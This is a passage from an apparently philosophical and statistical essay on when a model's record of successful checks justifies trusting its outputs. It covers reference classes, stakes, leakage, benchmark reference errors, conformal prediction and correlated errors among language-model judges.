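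Rival models are also harmless as long as they agree about the case at hand. Suppose two solubility models fit all the available tests and give the same predictions for small molecules but different predictions for large ones. A chemist needs to know which model is right only when working with a large molecule, and the tests cannot show which one is.

Oreskes and colleagues make two further points that do threaten claims about reliability. One concerns what some hydrologists call verification. They adjust a model until it fits half of the data and then compare it with the other half. The model usually fits that half poorly, so they adjust it again. Both halves have then been used to build the model, so its fit to them is no longer an external check.

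Models that fitted past data well have often predicted the future poorly. In a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what happened years later, no model had predicted accurately. In some cases the modellers had misunderstood the system, and in others conditions had changed in ways they did not foresee. Five studies are too few to give a general failure rate, but they show that a model can fit past data well and still predict poorly. The second premise therefore needs a record of predictions for data not used to build the model, and even that record supports belief only while the conditions under which it was made last.

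### Choosing the range

The third premise is the hardest of the three to establish, because every output belongs to many classes of cases, and the model's success rate may be different in each. Philosophers and statisticians call the choice between these classes the reference class problem.

Suppose that the chemist wants to know whether to believe a prediction about a large molecule that contains chlorine, and that the developers tested the solubility model on 1,000 compounds with these results:

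| Class to which the compound belongs | Compounds tested | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All compounds | 1,000 | 70% |
| Large molecules | 500 | 50% |
| Large molecules with chlorine | 40 | 75% |
| Large molecules with chlorine made in the chemist's laboratory | 4 | 25% |
| This compound | 0 | unknown |

Every row accurately reports the same test. The narrower classes resemble the compound more closely but contain fewer results, and the narrowest contains none. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class with enough tests, and to divide cases only by features that could plausibly affect the model's errors. The third row seems best under this rule, if chlorine is known to affect solubility and 40 tests are enough. Both conditions require judgement, and the second depends on how precise an answer the chemist needs. Chemists who choose the class after seeing the percentages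 can justify almost any level of confidence.

The proportion of each kind of case in the range also matters. Suppose the face classifier did correctly label 95% of the people in each of its two groups. About 39% of its photographs came from the criminal group, so about 92% of the people it labelled criminal would belong to that group. In a city where one person in a hundred is a criminal, only about 16% of the people it labelled criminal would be criminals. Its overall accuracy would be 95% on both the photographs and the city's population.

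Moving a system to a new place can change its performance in less predictable ways. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), the chapter's earlier preprint, discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had been a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the best judgement of local doctors. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. The example is weaker than it appears, because the outputs were compared with doctors' opinions and not with patients' outcomes, and critics have said that IBM exaggerated the American success. But it shows that a record from one country cannot be assumed to hold in another.

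The Ariane 5 rocket is a clearer case. It broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because software reused from Ariane 4 tried to store a value for horizontal velocity that was too large for the space allotted. The software had worked on Ariane 4, but that rocket flew differently, so even a hundred more successes on it would not have made the Ariane 5 flight any safer.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds to Humphreys's objection that a single, sufficiently serious error can mean a system no longer counts as reliable, even if the error barely changes the success rate. Durán answers that some such errors are bad luck. If an error does not recur when the program runs again under similar conditions, he argues, users can keep their assessment of the system. If it does recur, something was wrong with the evidence for reliability, and users should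 find out what. In one case, a program called NarxCare flagged a patient as a likely drug misuser because it counted the drugs prescribed for her pets.

For many machine learning models, running the program again is a poor test of whether an error was bad luck, because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. It would repeat a mistake about one strange photograph every time, however rare such photographs are. Searching for missing evidence is more useful, because it helps users redraw the range of cases the argument covers. After the NarxCare error, a doctor should stop relying on the overall success rate for patients with pets. Rare errors like this do not refute the argument, but they show that its users had wrongly included some cases.

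### The user, the stakes and the certifier

Even within the right range, a model's success rate may differ from that of the people who use it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that a belief based on a computation also depends on a person, who reads the output, interprets it and decides whether to accept it. The reliability that matters for belief therefore belongs to the person and the system together.

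One example is a robot that helps the police search buildings for radioactive material. Its screen may label an object "door, 100%". A newcomer may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The robot also draws a radiation map designed for solid sources. An officer who does not know this could misread the map in a laboratory where the air is contaminated.

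In Kim and colleagues' study of fluent answers, people who saw bare answers accepted wrong ones more often than right ones. If the chemist chose among the solubility model's predictions equally badly, about 67% of the accepted predictions would be right, compared with 70% for someone who accepted all of them. The model's record supports the belief of a user who accepts all the model's predictions, but it does not support that user's own selection from them. This narrows the first premise, since "process" has to include the user, so a test of the model alone may not be enough.

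Schmidt and Blatt also ask how often a process must be right to count as reliable. If it only has to be mostly right, 51% could be enough, which would be far too low for a map of radiation. They argue that the required rate rises with the moral stakes. They use a standard example from philosophy, in which someone drives home on a Friday without depositing a cheque, remembering that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, most people would say the person knows the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, many would say they don't know this and should check.

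Some philosophers reject this conclusion, holding that stakes affect only what one should do, not what one knows or may justifiably believe. The dispute matters little for trust, which is a willingness to act. Suppose an infallible solubility test costs $100 and a failed experiment costs $300. If a prediction has a 70% chance of being right, acting on it untested has an expected loss of 0.3 × $300 = $90. This is less than the cost of the test, so the chemist should skip it. If a failed experiment costs $10,000, the expected loss is $3,000, and the chemist should test. The same evidence about the model therefore justifies acting on the untested prediction only in the first case. In the second, skipping the test would make sense only if the prediction had a more than 99% chance of being right.

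The same reasoning answers part of Humphreys' objection. If a model errs once in 20 cases and each error costs $100, its errors cost $5 per prediction on average. If another errs once in 1,000 cases and each error costs $1 million, the average is $1,000. Users therefore need to know how serious a model's errors are as well as how frequent.

Higher stakes can also call for better evidence that a model has the success rate claimed for it. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan compares two image classifiers built in roughly the same way. One distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles, and the other supposedly detects sexual orientation from faces. Doctors already have strong independent evidence that a mole's appearance helps indicate whether it is melanoma. The claim that faces reveal sexual orientation is scientifically controversial,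 and people have used similar claims to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan argues that the second model therefore needs much more external support, such as further empirical research or stricter statistical thresholds, before scientists accept what it appears to show.

A missed melanoma can kill, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of stakes, because the two models also differ in how plausible they were to begin with. Sullivan also asks whether models can explain phenomena, which takes more than predicting them. But the main point also applies to prediction. A person who may be harmed by a wrong answer can reasonably demand more checks, and checks on more kinds of cases. The melanoma classifier needs them because it is accurate only on white skin.

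Few users can run such checks themselves. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most people must rely on certifiers, institutions that test systems to known standards and are open to public scrutiny. Certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, the problems its developers foresee and the measures they have taken. They would also have to assess users' training, since reliability depends on users too. For most users, the second premise therefore rests on testimony. Relying on testimony does not weaken the argument if the certifier is competent and honest, but a user who has no reason to think so is not justified in believing the model is reliable, even if the model is excellent.

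### Instruments and experts

People often defend their trust in models by comparing them to something they already trust, such as a thermometer or a doctor. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that neither comparison works for deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.

Duede first argues that a record of success is not enough by itself to justify belief in a network's predictions. Developers can often train many networks that score equally well on the same test but behave very differently in use. This is the problem of rival models again, but here the rivals disagree about predictions that people will rely on. Because the networks are opaque, nobody can pick out the good ones by inspecting them. Many real-world quantities also take extreme values far more often than they would under a bell curve, and a test may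 include few of the extreme cases that users will meet.

Trust in a physical instrument can rest on the physical process that produces its readings, as well as on its record. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation sets off a cascade of electrons in a gas whenever the conditions are right. Users don't need to understand the process. Seventeenth-century astronomers relied on telescopes without knowing the laws of optics that made them work, because they had good reason to think that a steady physical process connected the image to the sky. Duede argues that a neural network is a mathematical function, and that no such process guarantees that its output fits the world.

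The network is physically connected to the mole, since light from the mole reaches a camera whose signal determines the network's output. But we can't generalize from a few tests of a network as we can with a thermometer. A mercury thermometer that is right at 20 and 30 degrees will be right at 25, because mercury expands steadily. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it a toaster. Two scenes that look nearly the same to a person can therefore get very different labels.

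Some instruments are procedures that apply a theory, such as a simulation that solves known equations. Scientists trust such a procedure because they know which principles it uses and when those principles hold. They know the arithmetic a neural network performs, but not which principles it uses, if any.

The comparison with experts fails for a related reason. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Duede argues that the reputation and the review matter only because there is a proof that someone has examined. Even if a neural network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them. Current explanation methods estimate how a network's output would change if its input changed, but they don't give the reasons for the output.

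The argument about experts does not apply to every output of a neural network. A formal proof, such as Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, consists of reasons that a proof checker can examine, even if the model that wrote it is opaque. Duede grants that opacity is irrelevant when scientists can verify an output independently.

Duede assumes that trust in deep learning can be justified and proposes that the justification is of a new kind, which may come from observing and experimenting on the networks themselves. The objection does not defeat the argument from a good record, because a random sample of cases still gives a fair estimate of how often a model is right in cases drawn in the same way, whatever happens inside the model. Duede shows that users' confidence in thermometers or mathematicians does not justify extending that estimate to other cases. To extend it, users need tests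 under the new conditions or experiments that reveal what the model responds to.

### Someone to hold responsible

Koskinen objects that computational reliabilism leaves out the people scientists depend on. Scientists constantly use results they cannot check, and many philosophers hold that this is acceptable only because scientists trust one another in a moral sense. That is, scientists count on their colleagues to be honest and careful, and can hold them responsible if they are not. On this view, a biologist who does not understand a microscope can still use it, because its designers understand it and are accountable for it.

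This chain breaks with a neural network because its developers do not fully understand how it reaches its results, so nobody can take full and informed responsibility for them. Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque systems, but argues that they confuse trust with reliance and ignore responsibility. The problem also affects value judgements. A system that classifies medical images has to balance missed diseases against false alarms, and scientists want to know that someone accountable considered the balance acceptable.

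This objection does not defeat the argument, because the argument concerns justified belief, not moral trust. Someone who knows that a thermometer has been right 99% of the time has a reason to believe its next reading, even if no one would accept blame for an error. Testers can also measure some of the value judgements from outside, by counting how many diseases a classifier misses and how many false alarms it raises. A hospital can then decide whether to accept those rates, but only for the kinds of error that testers think to measure.

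Koskinen does refute the idea that a good record could replace trust between people. The drug chatbot's record exists because pharmacists compared 10,000 answers with the evidence and reported the results honestly. A pharmacist who relies on that record depends on the testers' care in choosing the questions, judging the answers and reporting the failures. The testers can take responsibility for all of this without understanding how the chatbot works. If they left out the questions it got wrong, the 99% figure would not be evidence of its accuracy, and information about the chatbot's fluency would not reveal the omission.

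## How much a number of successful checks can show

Even testers who report every failure can overestimate how much their results show. Suppose pharmacists check 300 of a chatbot's answers about drug interactions and find no errors. A chatbot that gets one in 500 answers wrong would pass the same test more than half the time.

### No errors in n checks

A clean record does limit how high the error rate could plausibly be. If the error rate is p and the pharmacists choose the answers at random, the chance of finding n right answers and no wrong ones is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

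p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is called the rule of three.

| Checks without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A single error among the 300 answers would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had never had a disaster with a new procedure. None of the published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations that Eypasch examined included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk per operation still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

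The probability that the next answer is wrong differs from the bound. It is the average of all the error rates the chatbot might have, weighted by how probable each one is, so it depends on what people knew before the test. If they considered every error rate from 0 to 100% equally probable then, the probability that the next answer is wrong after n clean checks is 1 / (n + 2). After 300 clean checks, this is about 0.33%, a third of the bound.

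People often know more than that beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, so doctors could expect a low rate from the new one too. Starting from that expectation, Winkler and colleagues calculate a risk of 0.022% for the next patient, about one eightieth of the bound. Users of a chatbot with no well-studied predecessor have much less to start from.

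Using the upper bound as the error rate can make an alarm look less serious than it is, even though it may seem the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If we take the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate, the probability that she had the disorder is below 2%. With Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate, it is about 5%.

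### Checks from the same source as the next case

The rule of three assumes that the checked and future cases come from the same source, and that each checked case is drawn from it independently and at random. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that under these conditions, a model's success rate in the test is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on future cases. A random sample can still be unrepresentative by chance, but this is rare when the sample is large.

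The assumption fails if users apply the model to a new population or if the checks largely repeat one another. Suppose the pharmacists' 300 questions concern only ten drugs, and the chatbot answers either all or none of the questions about a given drug correctly. The pharmacists have then effectively made only ten checks, and the upper bound on the share of drugs it gets wrong is 26% rather than 1%.

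More checks reduce only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) separates this statistical uncertainty from systematic uncertainty, which can come from faulty instruments, unbalanced data and wrong assumptions in the model. Newton's laws passed more than two centuries of tests before physicists found that they do not always hold. A million more tests under the same conditions would have made the estimates more precise without showing where the laws fail.

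### Groups hidden in an average

Even a large random sample gives little information about small groups within it. Suppose the chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 50 of the questions are about doses for children. It could be right on only 30 of those 50 and on 920 of the other 950:

- all questions: 950 / 1,000 = 95%
- questions about children: 30 / 50 = 60%
- other questions: 920 / 950 ≈ 97%

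The overall score would be the same if all 50 errors were about children and the chatbot never got such a question right.

A clean record also shows less about a small group of questions than about the whole set. If one question in 20 is about children, 300 random checks will include about 15 of them. Even if all 15 answers are right, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is about 18%. To lower it to 1%, the pharmacists would need 300 correct answers about children, so they would have to choose those questions deliberately or check about 6,000 at random.

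Testers who look for weak groups after seeing the results face the opposite problem, because some groups will look weak by chance. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases of every kind, and its testers divide 1,000 results into 20 groups of 50. There is about an even chance that at least one group will have six or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 12%. Twenty errors in one group would be far too many to attribute to chance, but testers who find a smaller excess need new cases from the same group to tell whether it is real.

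### Choosing which outputs to check

People who use a model at work rarely check its outputs at random. They test the ones that seem doubtful, or the ones they hope to use. Suppose a chemist sorts the solubility model's 1,000 predictions by whether they look plausible:

| How the prediction looks | Predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| Doubtful | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

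A chemist who measured only the doubtful predictions would conclude that the model is right 40% of the time, or 90% if they measured only the plausible ones. Both conclusions would be wrong even if every measurement were accurate.

Measuring the doubtful predictions is still a good way to catch mistakes. It finds 240 of the 300 errors in 400 tests, while 400 random tests would find about 120. To estimate reliability as well, the chemist can measure a random sample of the plausible predictions and weight each group's accuracy by its share of all predictions, which gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.

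Researchers sometimes select test cases in ways that make a model look better than it is. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes an autism study that left out borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so the model probably did better in the study than it would in a clinic. Selection also happens after testing. Scorzato notes that successful applications of machine learning are much more likely to be published than failures.

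Selection can also make models look worse. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that the AI company OpenAI released in 2024. The people who wrote the questions saw four answers from OpenAI's models to each one and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). A low score on SimpleQA therefore does not mean that a model gets most ordinary factual questions wrong.

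In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made a corrected version of the SimpleQA test and measured how the choice of questions affects scores. In the last filtering step, they removed 73 questions that all the leading models they consulted had answered correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6, although the model had not changed.

### Tests that a bad model would fail

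Whether agreement is good evidence also depends on how a bad model would have done on the same test. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if the claim, were it false, would very probably have failed. Passing a test supports the claim if the test is severe, but not if almost anything would pass it. The likelihood ratio expresses a similar idea for a single output.

Suppose 90% of the compounds in a laboratory dissolve in water, and a program answers "dissolves" for every compound. It has a 35% chance of being right about ten randomly chosen compounds in a row. Ten successes are therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise insoluble compounds. A test with five soluble and five insoluble compounds would test that claim much better, because the program would get all five insoluble ones wrong.

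The balanced test does not replace the random one, because only a random sample would show that the program is correct for 90% of the laboratory's compounds. Testers who want to know both how often a model is right and whether it can recognise insoluble compounds may need two sets of cases.

The rule of three can be read the same way. If the chatbot's error rate were 1%, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, so finding none is a severe test of the claim that the rate is below 1%. It is a weak test of the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, because a chatbot with exactly that rate would show no errors 74% of the time.

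A model's fit to the data it was built from is often no test of the model. Grote and colleagues point out that a deep neural network trained on white noise, which contains no pattern to learn, will fit the noise closely and then fail on new data. So a network's fit to real data does not show that it has learned anything that holds for new cases.

### New data and leaked data

Developers therefore hold back some of their data as a test set. Grote and colleagues stress that the simple statistical guarantee applies only if developers never use it to choose a model, so they can use each test set only once.

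Reusing a test set to compare models inflates the best score, even if no model ever trains on the test cases. Suppose developers test 20 solubility models on the same 100 compounds, and each model is right 70% of the time on compounds in general. If their errors are independent, the best score will typically be about 79% by chance, but the model that earned it will still be right about 70% of the time on new compounds. With 10,000 test compounds, the best score would typically be only about 71%.

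Choosing a model by its test score is one form of leakage, in which a model or its developers gain information during development that would not be available for a new case. Kapoor and Narayanan list several others. In one study of tissue images, the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, although the researchers wanted to predict mutations in new patients. Another study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people took drugs for it.

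Four papers on predicting civil wars reported that complex machine learning models were much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the data leakage in these papers, the complex models did not perform substantially better.

A running list of papers affected by leakage, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, grew from 294 papers in 17 fields in 2023 to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals do not show how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Among those reviews, the share of affected papers ranged from 18 of 122 in one on neuroimaging to all 17 in one on satellite imaging. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by van de Mortel and van Wingen, in which 45% of the brain-imaging studies in a meta-analysis used procedures consistent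 with leakage.

How much a leak inflates a model's score depends on the kind of leak. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, analyzed 2,047 tabular datasets, once correctly and once with a single deliberate leak. Roth measured the area under the curve, the kind of score that Wu and Zhang reported for their face classifier. Choosing among models by their test results raised the score by 0.040 on average and inflated it on 92% of the datasets. Training a model from ten random starting points and reporting the best result raised the score by 0.045, though this effect disappeared in datasets of 5,000 cases or more. Rescaling all the data before splitting them, an error that textbooks often warn about, changed the score by no more than 0.005.

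Roth also examined the margins of error that researchers commonly report when they estimate a score by repeatedly splitting one dataset. Margins that should have been right 95% of the time were right only 55% of the time. It is unclear how far any of these results apply to images or text.

Language models can see test questions in their training text, and those with web access can also find the answers during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025) examined three search systems from the company Perplexity. The systems retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, and about 1% of those in SimpleQA. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Other websites may hold copies too,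 so the true shares of affected questions are probably higher.

### Errors in the reference

A check can also fail because the recorded answer is wrong. Wei and colleagues kept a SimpleQA question only if two people had independently given the same answer. They then asked a third person to answer 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. By hand, Wei and colleagues sorted them as follows:

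- 15 were right, and the grader had made a mistake
- 7 were incomplete
- 6 contradicted the source that the third person had cited
- 28 revealed a real problem with the question or its recorded answer

They therefore estimated the test's own error rate at around 3%. Reputable sources sometimes disagreed, and some questions had more than one right answer. The estimate could be too low, because a mistake that all three people made would not show up.

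If 3% of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 97%. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports 97.1% for its model V3.2-Exp with tools such as web search. A score of 95% with web search is therefore close to the highest meaningful score on SimpleQA. A model can score above 97% only by matching some of the wrong answers, for instance by finding the web page that misled the question's author.

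The same 3% makes it hard to say how accurate a model with a score of 95% is. If the model gave the true answer to every question with a wrong reference, the grader marked those answers wrong, and the model's real accuracy is 98%. If it repeated every wrong reference, its real accuracy is 92%. An uncertainty of 3 points either way would hardly matter for a model that scores 40%, but here it means the real error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

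When a program generates the reference answers, one bug can affect many of them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a test of tax calculations whose reference program failed to apply a stated rule that one amount could not fall below zero. Applying the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, or 9%.

The program that compares the two answers can make a mistake even when both are right. In an experiment in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a language model answered 400 questions without a hint and 400 with a misleading one. All 800 answers were right, but the scoring program marked only 154 right in the first group and none in the second, which made the hint appear to have a large effect. The prompt had asked the model to add a source marker, and the program treated the marker as part of the answer. The model added the marker more often when it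 had received the hint.

In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, 168 of 3,042 results initially looked like failures of reasoning, because the model was marked wrong even when it was given the relevant policy text. Many of these answers were right but worded differently from the reference, and one differed only in the type of dash. The researchers rewrote the affected questions as multiple choice, and the number of apparent failures fell to 77. Part of that drop may have occurred because listing the options made the questions easier.

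### Turning past errors into a range

So far, each check has had one of two results, right or wrong. Many models instead predict a quantity, and each check measures how far off the prediction was. Conformal prediction, a method that the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses these past errors to put a range around the next prediction.

The chemist first collects n calibration cases, which are measured compounds that nobody used to build the model. For each one, the chemist records the size of the error, the distance between the predicted and measured values, and then sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To get a range that misses the true value with a probability of at most α, the chemist calculates

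k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

and takes the kth smallest error, called q. The range for a new compound runs from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q, and

probability that the range contains the true value ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest error is 0.8 on the logarithmic scale chemists use for solubility, and the model predicts −3.0 for a new compound. The range is then −3.8 to −2.2.

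The guarantee follows from ranking the errors by size. The new compound's unknown error and the 99 known errors make 100 in total. If the compounds are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true value.

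This argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model makes larger errors, so its ranges are wider, and a user can see from their width that the predictions are of little use. If the model only answers "dissolves" or "does not dissolve", the method gives a set of possible answers, which may contain both.

A small calibration set limits how strong the guarantee can be. With 99 cases, a 99% range has to use the largest error. A 99.9% range would need the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which does not exist, so the only range that satisfies the guarantee is infinitely wide. The chemist would need at least 999 cases to get a finite 99.9% range.

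The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the chemist might have drawn. For any particular set of 99 cases, the share of future ranges that contain the true value will typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

The 90% figure is also an average over compounds, so, like an overall score, it can hide poor results for some groups. If one compound in 20 is of an unusual kind, the ranges could contain the true value for 93% of ordinary compounds and only 33% of unusual ones, and the overall figure would still be 90%. To get a guarantee for the unusual compounds, the chemist has to calibrate on them separately, with enough measurements of them.

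The guarantee no longer holds if the compounds stop being exchangeable, which can happen when the laboratory starts a new project or when the chemist applies the ranges only to predictions that look promising. The new errors may then tend to be larger than the 99 old ones, but the formula will still produce ranges of the same width.

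## When a check is independent of the model it tests

A check that compares a model's answers with a reference can be wrong too. If its mistakes differ from the model's, the two will usually disagree, which warns the user. If they make the same mistake, they agree and the wrong answer passes. A check is independent of a model to the degree that its errors are unrelated to the model's. For a yes-or-no question, a fully independent check is wrong as often when the model is right as when the model is wrong.

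By this definition, the chemist's laboratory test is not fully independent of the solubility model, because its error rates on those two groups are 5% and 10%. It makes 65 errors in 1,000 compounds. The next table keeps that total and changes only how the errors are split between the two groups.

| Where the test's errors fall | Right predictions that pass | Wrong predictions that pass | Share of passing predictions that are right |
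|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the model's right predictions | 635 | 0 | 100% |
| Evenly on all predictions (independent) | 655 | 20 | 97% |
| As in the original example | 665 | 30 | 96% |
| Only on the model's wrong predictions | 700 | 65 | 92% |

Each of the four tests is right for 93.5% of compounds. A check's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to determine how strongly a pass supports the model's prediction.

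### A second check

A chemist who is not satisfied with 96% can run a second test with the same error rates. How much this helps depends on whether the two tests err independently of each other. Two good tests will often agree simply because both detect the truth, so the errors have to be unrelated among the right predictions and among the wrong ones taken separately. Of the 665 right and 30 wrong predictions that pass the first test:

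- if the errors are independent, 632 right and 3 wrong ones also pass the second, so about 99.5% of those that pass both are right
- if the second test repeats the first one's verdict in half of all cases, about 648 right and 16 or 17 wrong ones pass, so about 97.5% are right
- if it always repeats the verdict, all 695 pass and the figure stays at 96%

The likelihood ratio of the second agreement is 9.5 in the first case and 0.975 / 0.55, or about 1.8, in the second. Tests can share errors for ordinary reasons. If the sample is impure, two or even three instruments that measure it will probably all give wrong readings.

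### Whether varied evidence confirms more

The calculation illustrates what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of a single kind. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) showed that the thesis has exceptions, though most scientists would probably accept it without argument.

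In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability *a* whatever the truth is. The user doesn't know which kind it is, and gives it a probability *r* of being reliable. Suppose the user receives two positive reports. They could come from one instrument or from two independent ones, and the single instrument provides more confirmation when

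(1 − r) × (1 − a) > 1/2

A second positive report can be stronger evidence when it comes from the same instrument than when it comes from a different one, if the instruments are probably unreliable and unreliable ones seldom give positive reports. Suppose a chemist has some cheap sensors, each with a 20% chance of being reliable. An unreliable sensor reports "dissolves" 20% of the time, whether or not the compound dissolves. Before any test, the probability that the compound dissolves is 50%. One positive report raises it to 69%. A second raises it to 84% if it comes from another sensor, but to 88% if it comes from the same one.

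This is because a second report from the same sensor is also evidence of whether that sensor is reliable. A sensor that reports at random would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so two positive reports raise the chance that the sensor is reliable from 20% to 76%. With two sensors, each gives only one report, and the chance that any given one is reliable rises only to 46%.

Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objects that unreliable instruments are usually biased, not random. A badly calibrated sensor tends to make the same mistake every time. Suppose that 20% of the unreliable sensors always report "dissolves" and the others never do. The first report is worth as much as before, but the same sensor is now certain to repeat it:

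| Source of the two positive reports | Unreliable sensors answer at random | Unreliable sensors are biased |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 88% | 69% |
| Two independent sensors | 84% | 84% |

Claveau's assumption suits most trained networks better, since running one twice on the same compound only repeats its answer.

Claveau's change makes the thesis hold when the choice is between complete independence and complete dependence. The thesis still has exceptions when instruments are partly independent. In this model, these occur only if each instrument is at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and few people would rely on such an instrument.

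This defence does not cover another kind of variety, testing different consequences of a hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* gives an example in which the source is 75% likely to be reliable. As an illustration, suppose the source is an instrument, and a chemist thinks there is a 50% chance that a sample is contaminated. Contamination has two signs, each of which appears in 33% of contaminated samples and 1% of clean ones. The instrument reports the first sign, which raises the probability of contamination to 79%. If it then reports the second sign, the probability falls to 67%.

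Even a contaminated sample would show both signs only about 11% of the time, whereas an instrument biased towards positive reports would always report both. The second report therefore makes bias in the instrument more likely, which undermines the first report too. Measuring the first sign again would have left the probability at 79%. Claveau and Grenier also found by numerical search that making sources more independent can weaken confirmation, however reliable the sources are likely to be. They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

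These models assume that an unreliable instrument's reports are unrelated to the truth. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2021) drops that assumption. In its model, reliable instruments make some random errors, and biased ones lean towards positive reports but still respond to the truth. The thesis still has exceptions, but they are considerably rarer, and it holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

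The result in their model depends on how the two kinds of instrument compare in their rates of true and false positives. Suppose an unbiased study detects 80% of real effects and reports 5% of unreal effects, while a biased study reports every real effect. Repeating a study from the same source then gives more confirmation than using another source only if the biased study reports fewer than 6.25% of unreal effects. A study that close to the unbiased rate of 5% would hardly count as biased.

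The exceptions arise because users learn about an instrument from the same reports they use to judge the hypothesis. If they have already measured the instrument's error rates on other cases, they have much less to learn about it, and the usual reason for preferring independent checks applies.

### Different language models, same mistakes

Many developers now use one language model to check another because it is cheaper than asking experts. They often choose a model from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes.

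*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using published results for hundreds of models. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

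Suppose we replace the solubility model with a language model that answers 70% of such questions correctly, and an equally accurate model checks it by answering the same questions. What does their agreement show?

- If the two err independently and pick wrong options at random, about 94% of the answers they agree on are right.
- If they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both err, the figure is 90%.
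- If the checker also errs on 60% of the questions that the first model gets wrong, with the same overall accuracy, it is 84%.

If the models found the same questions difficult in this way but picked wrong options at random, the figure would be about 91%. Each kind of overlap therefore weakens the check by about the same amount on its own, and the two together weaken it more.

Panels of models have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli measured the panel's independence with a standard statistical formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

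effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is about 2.2.

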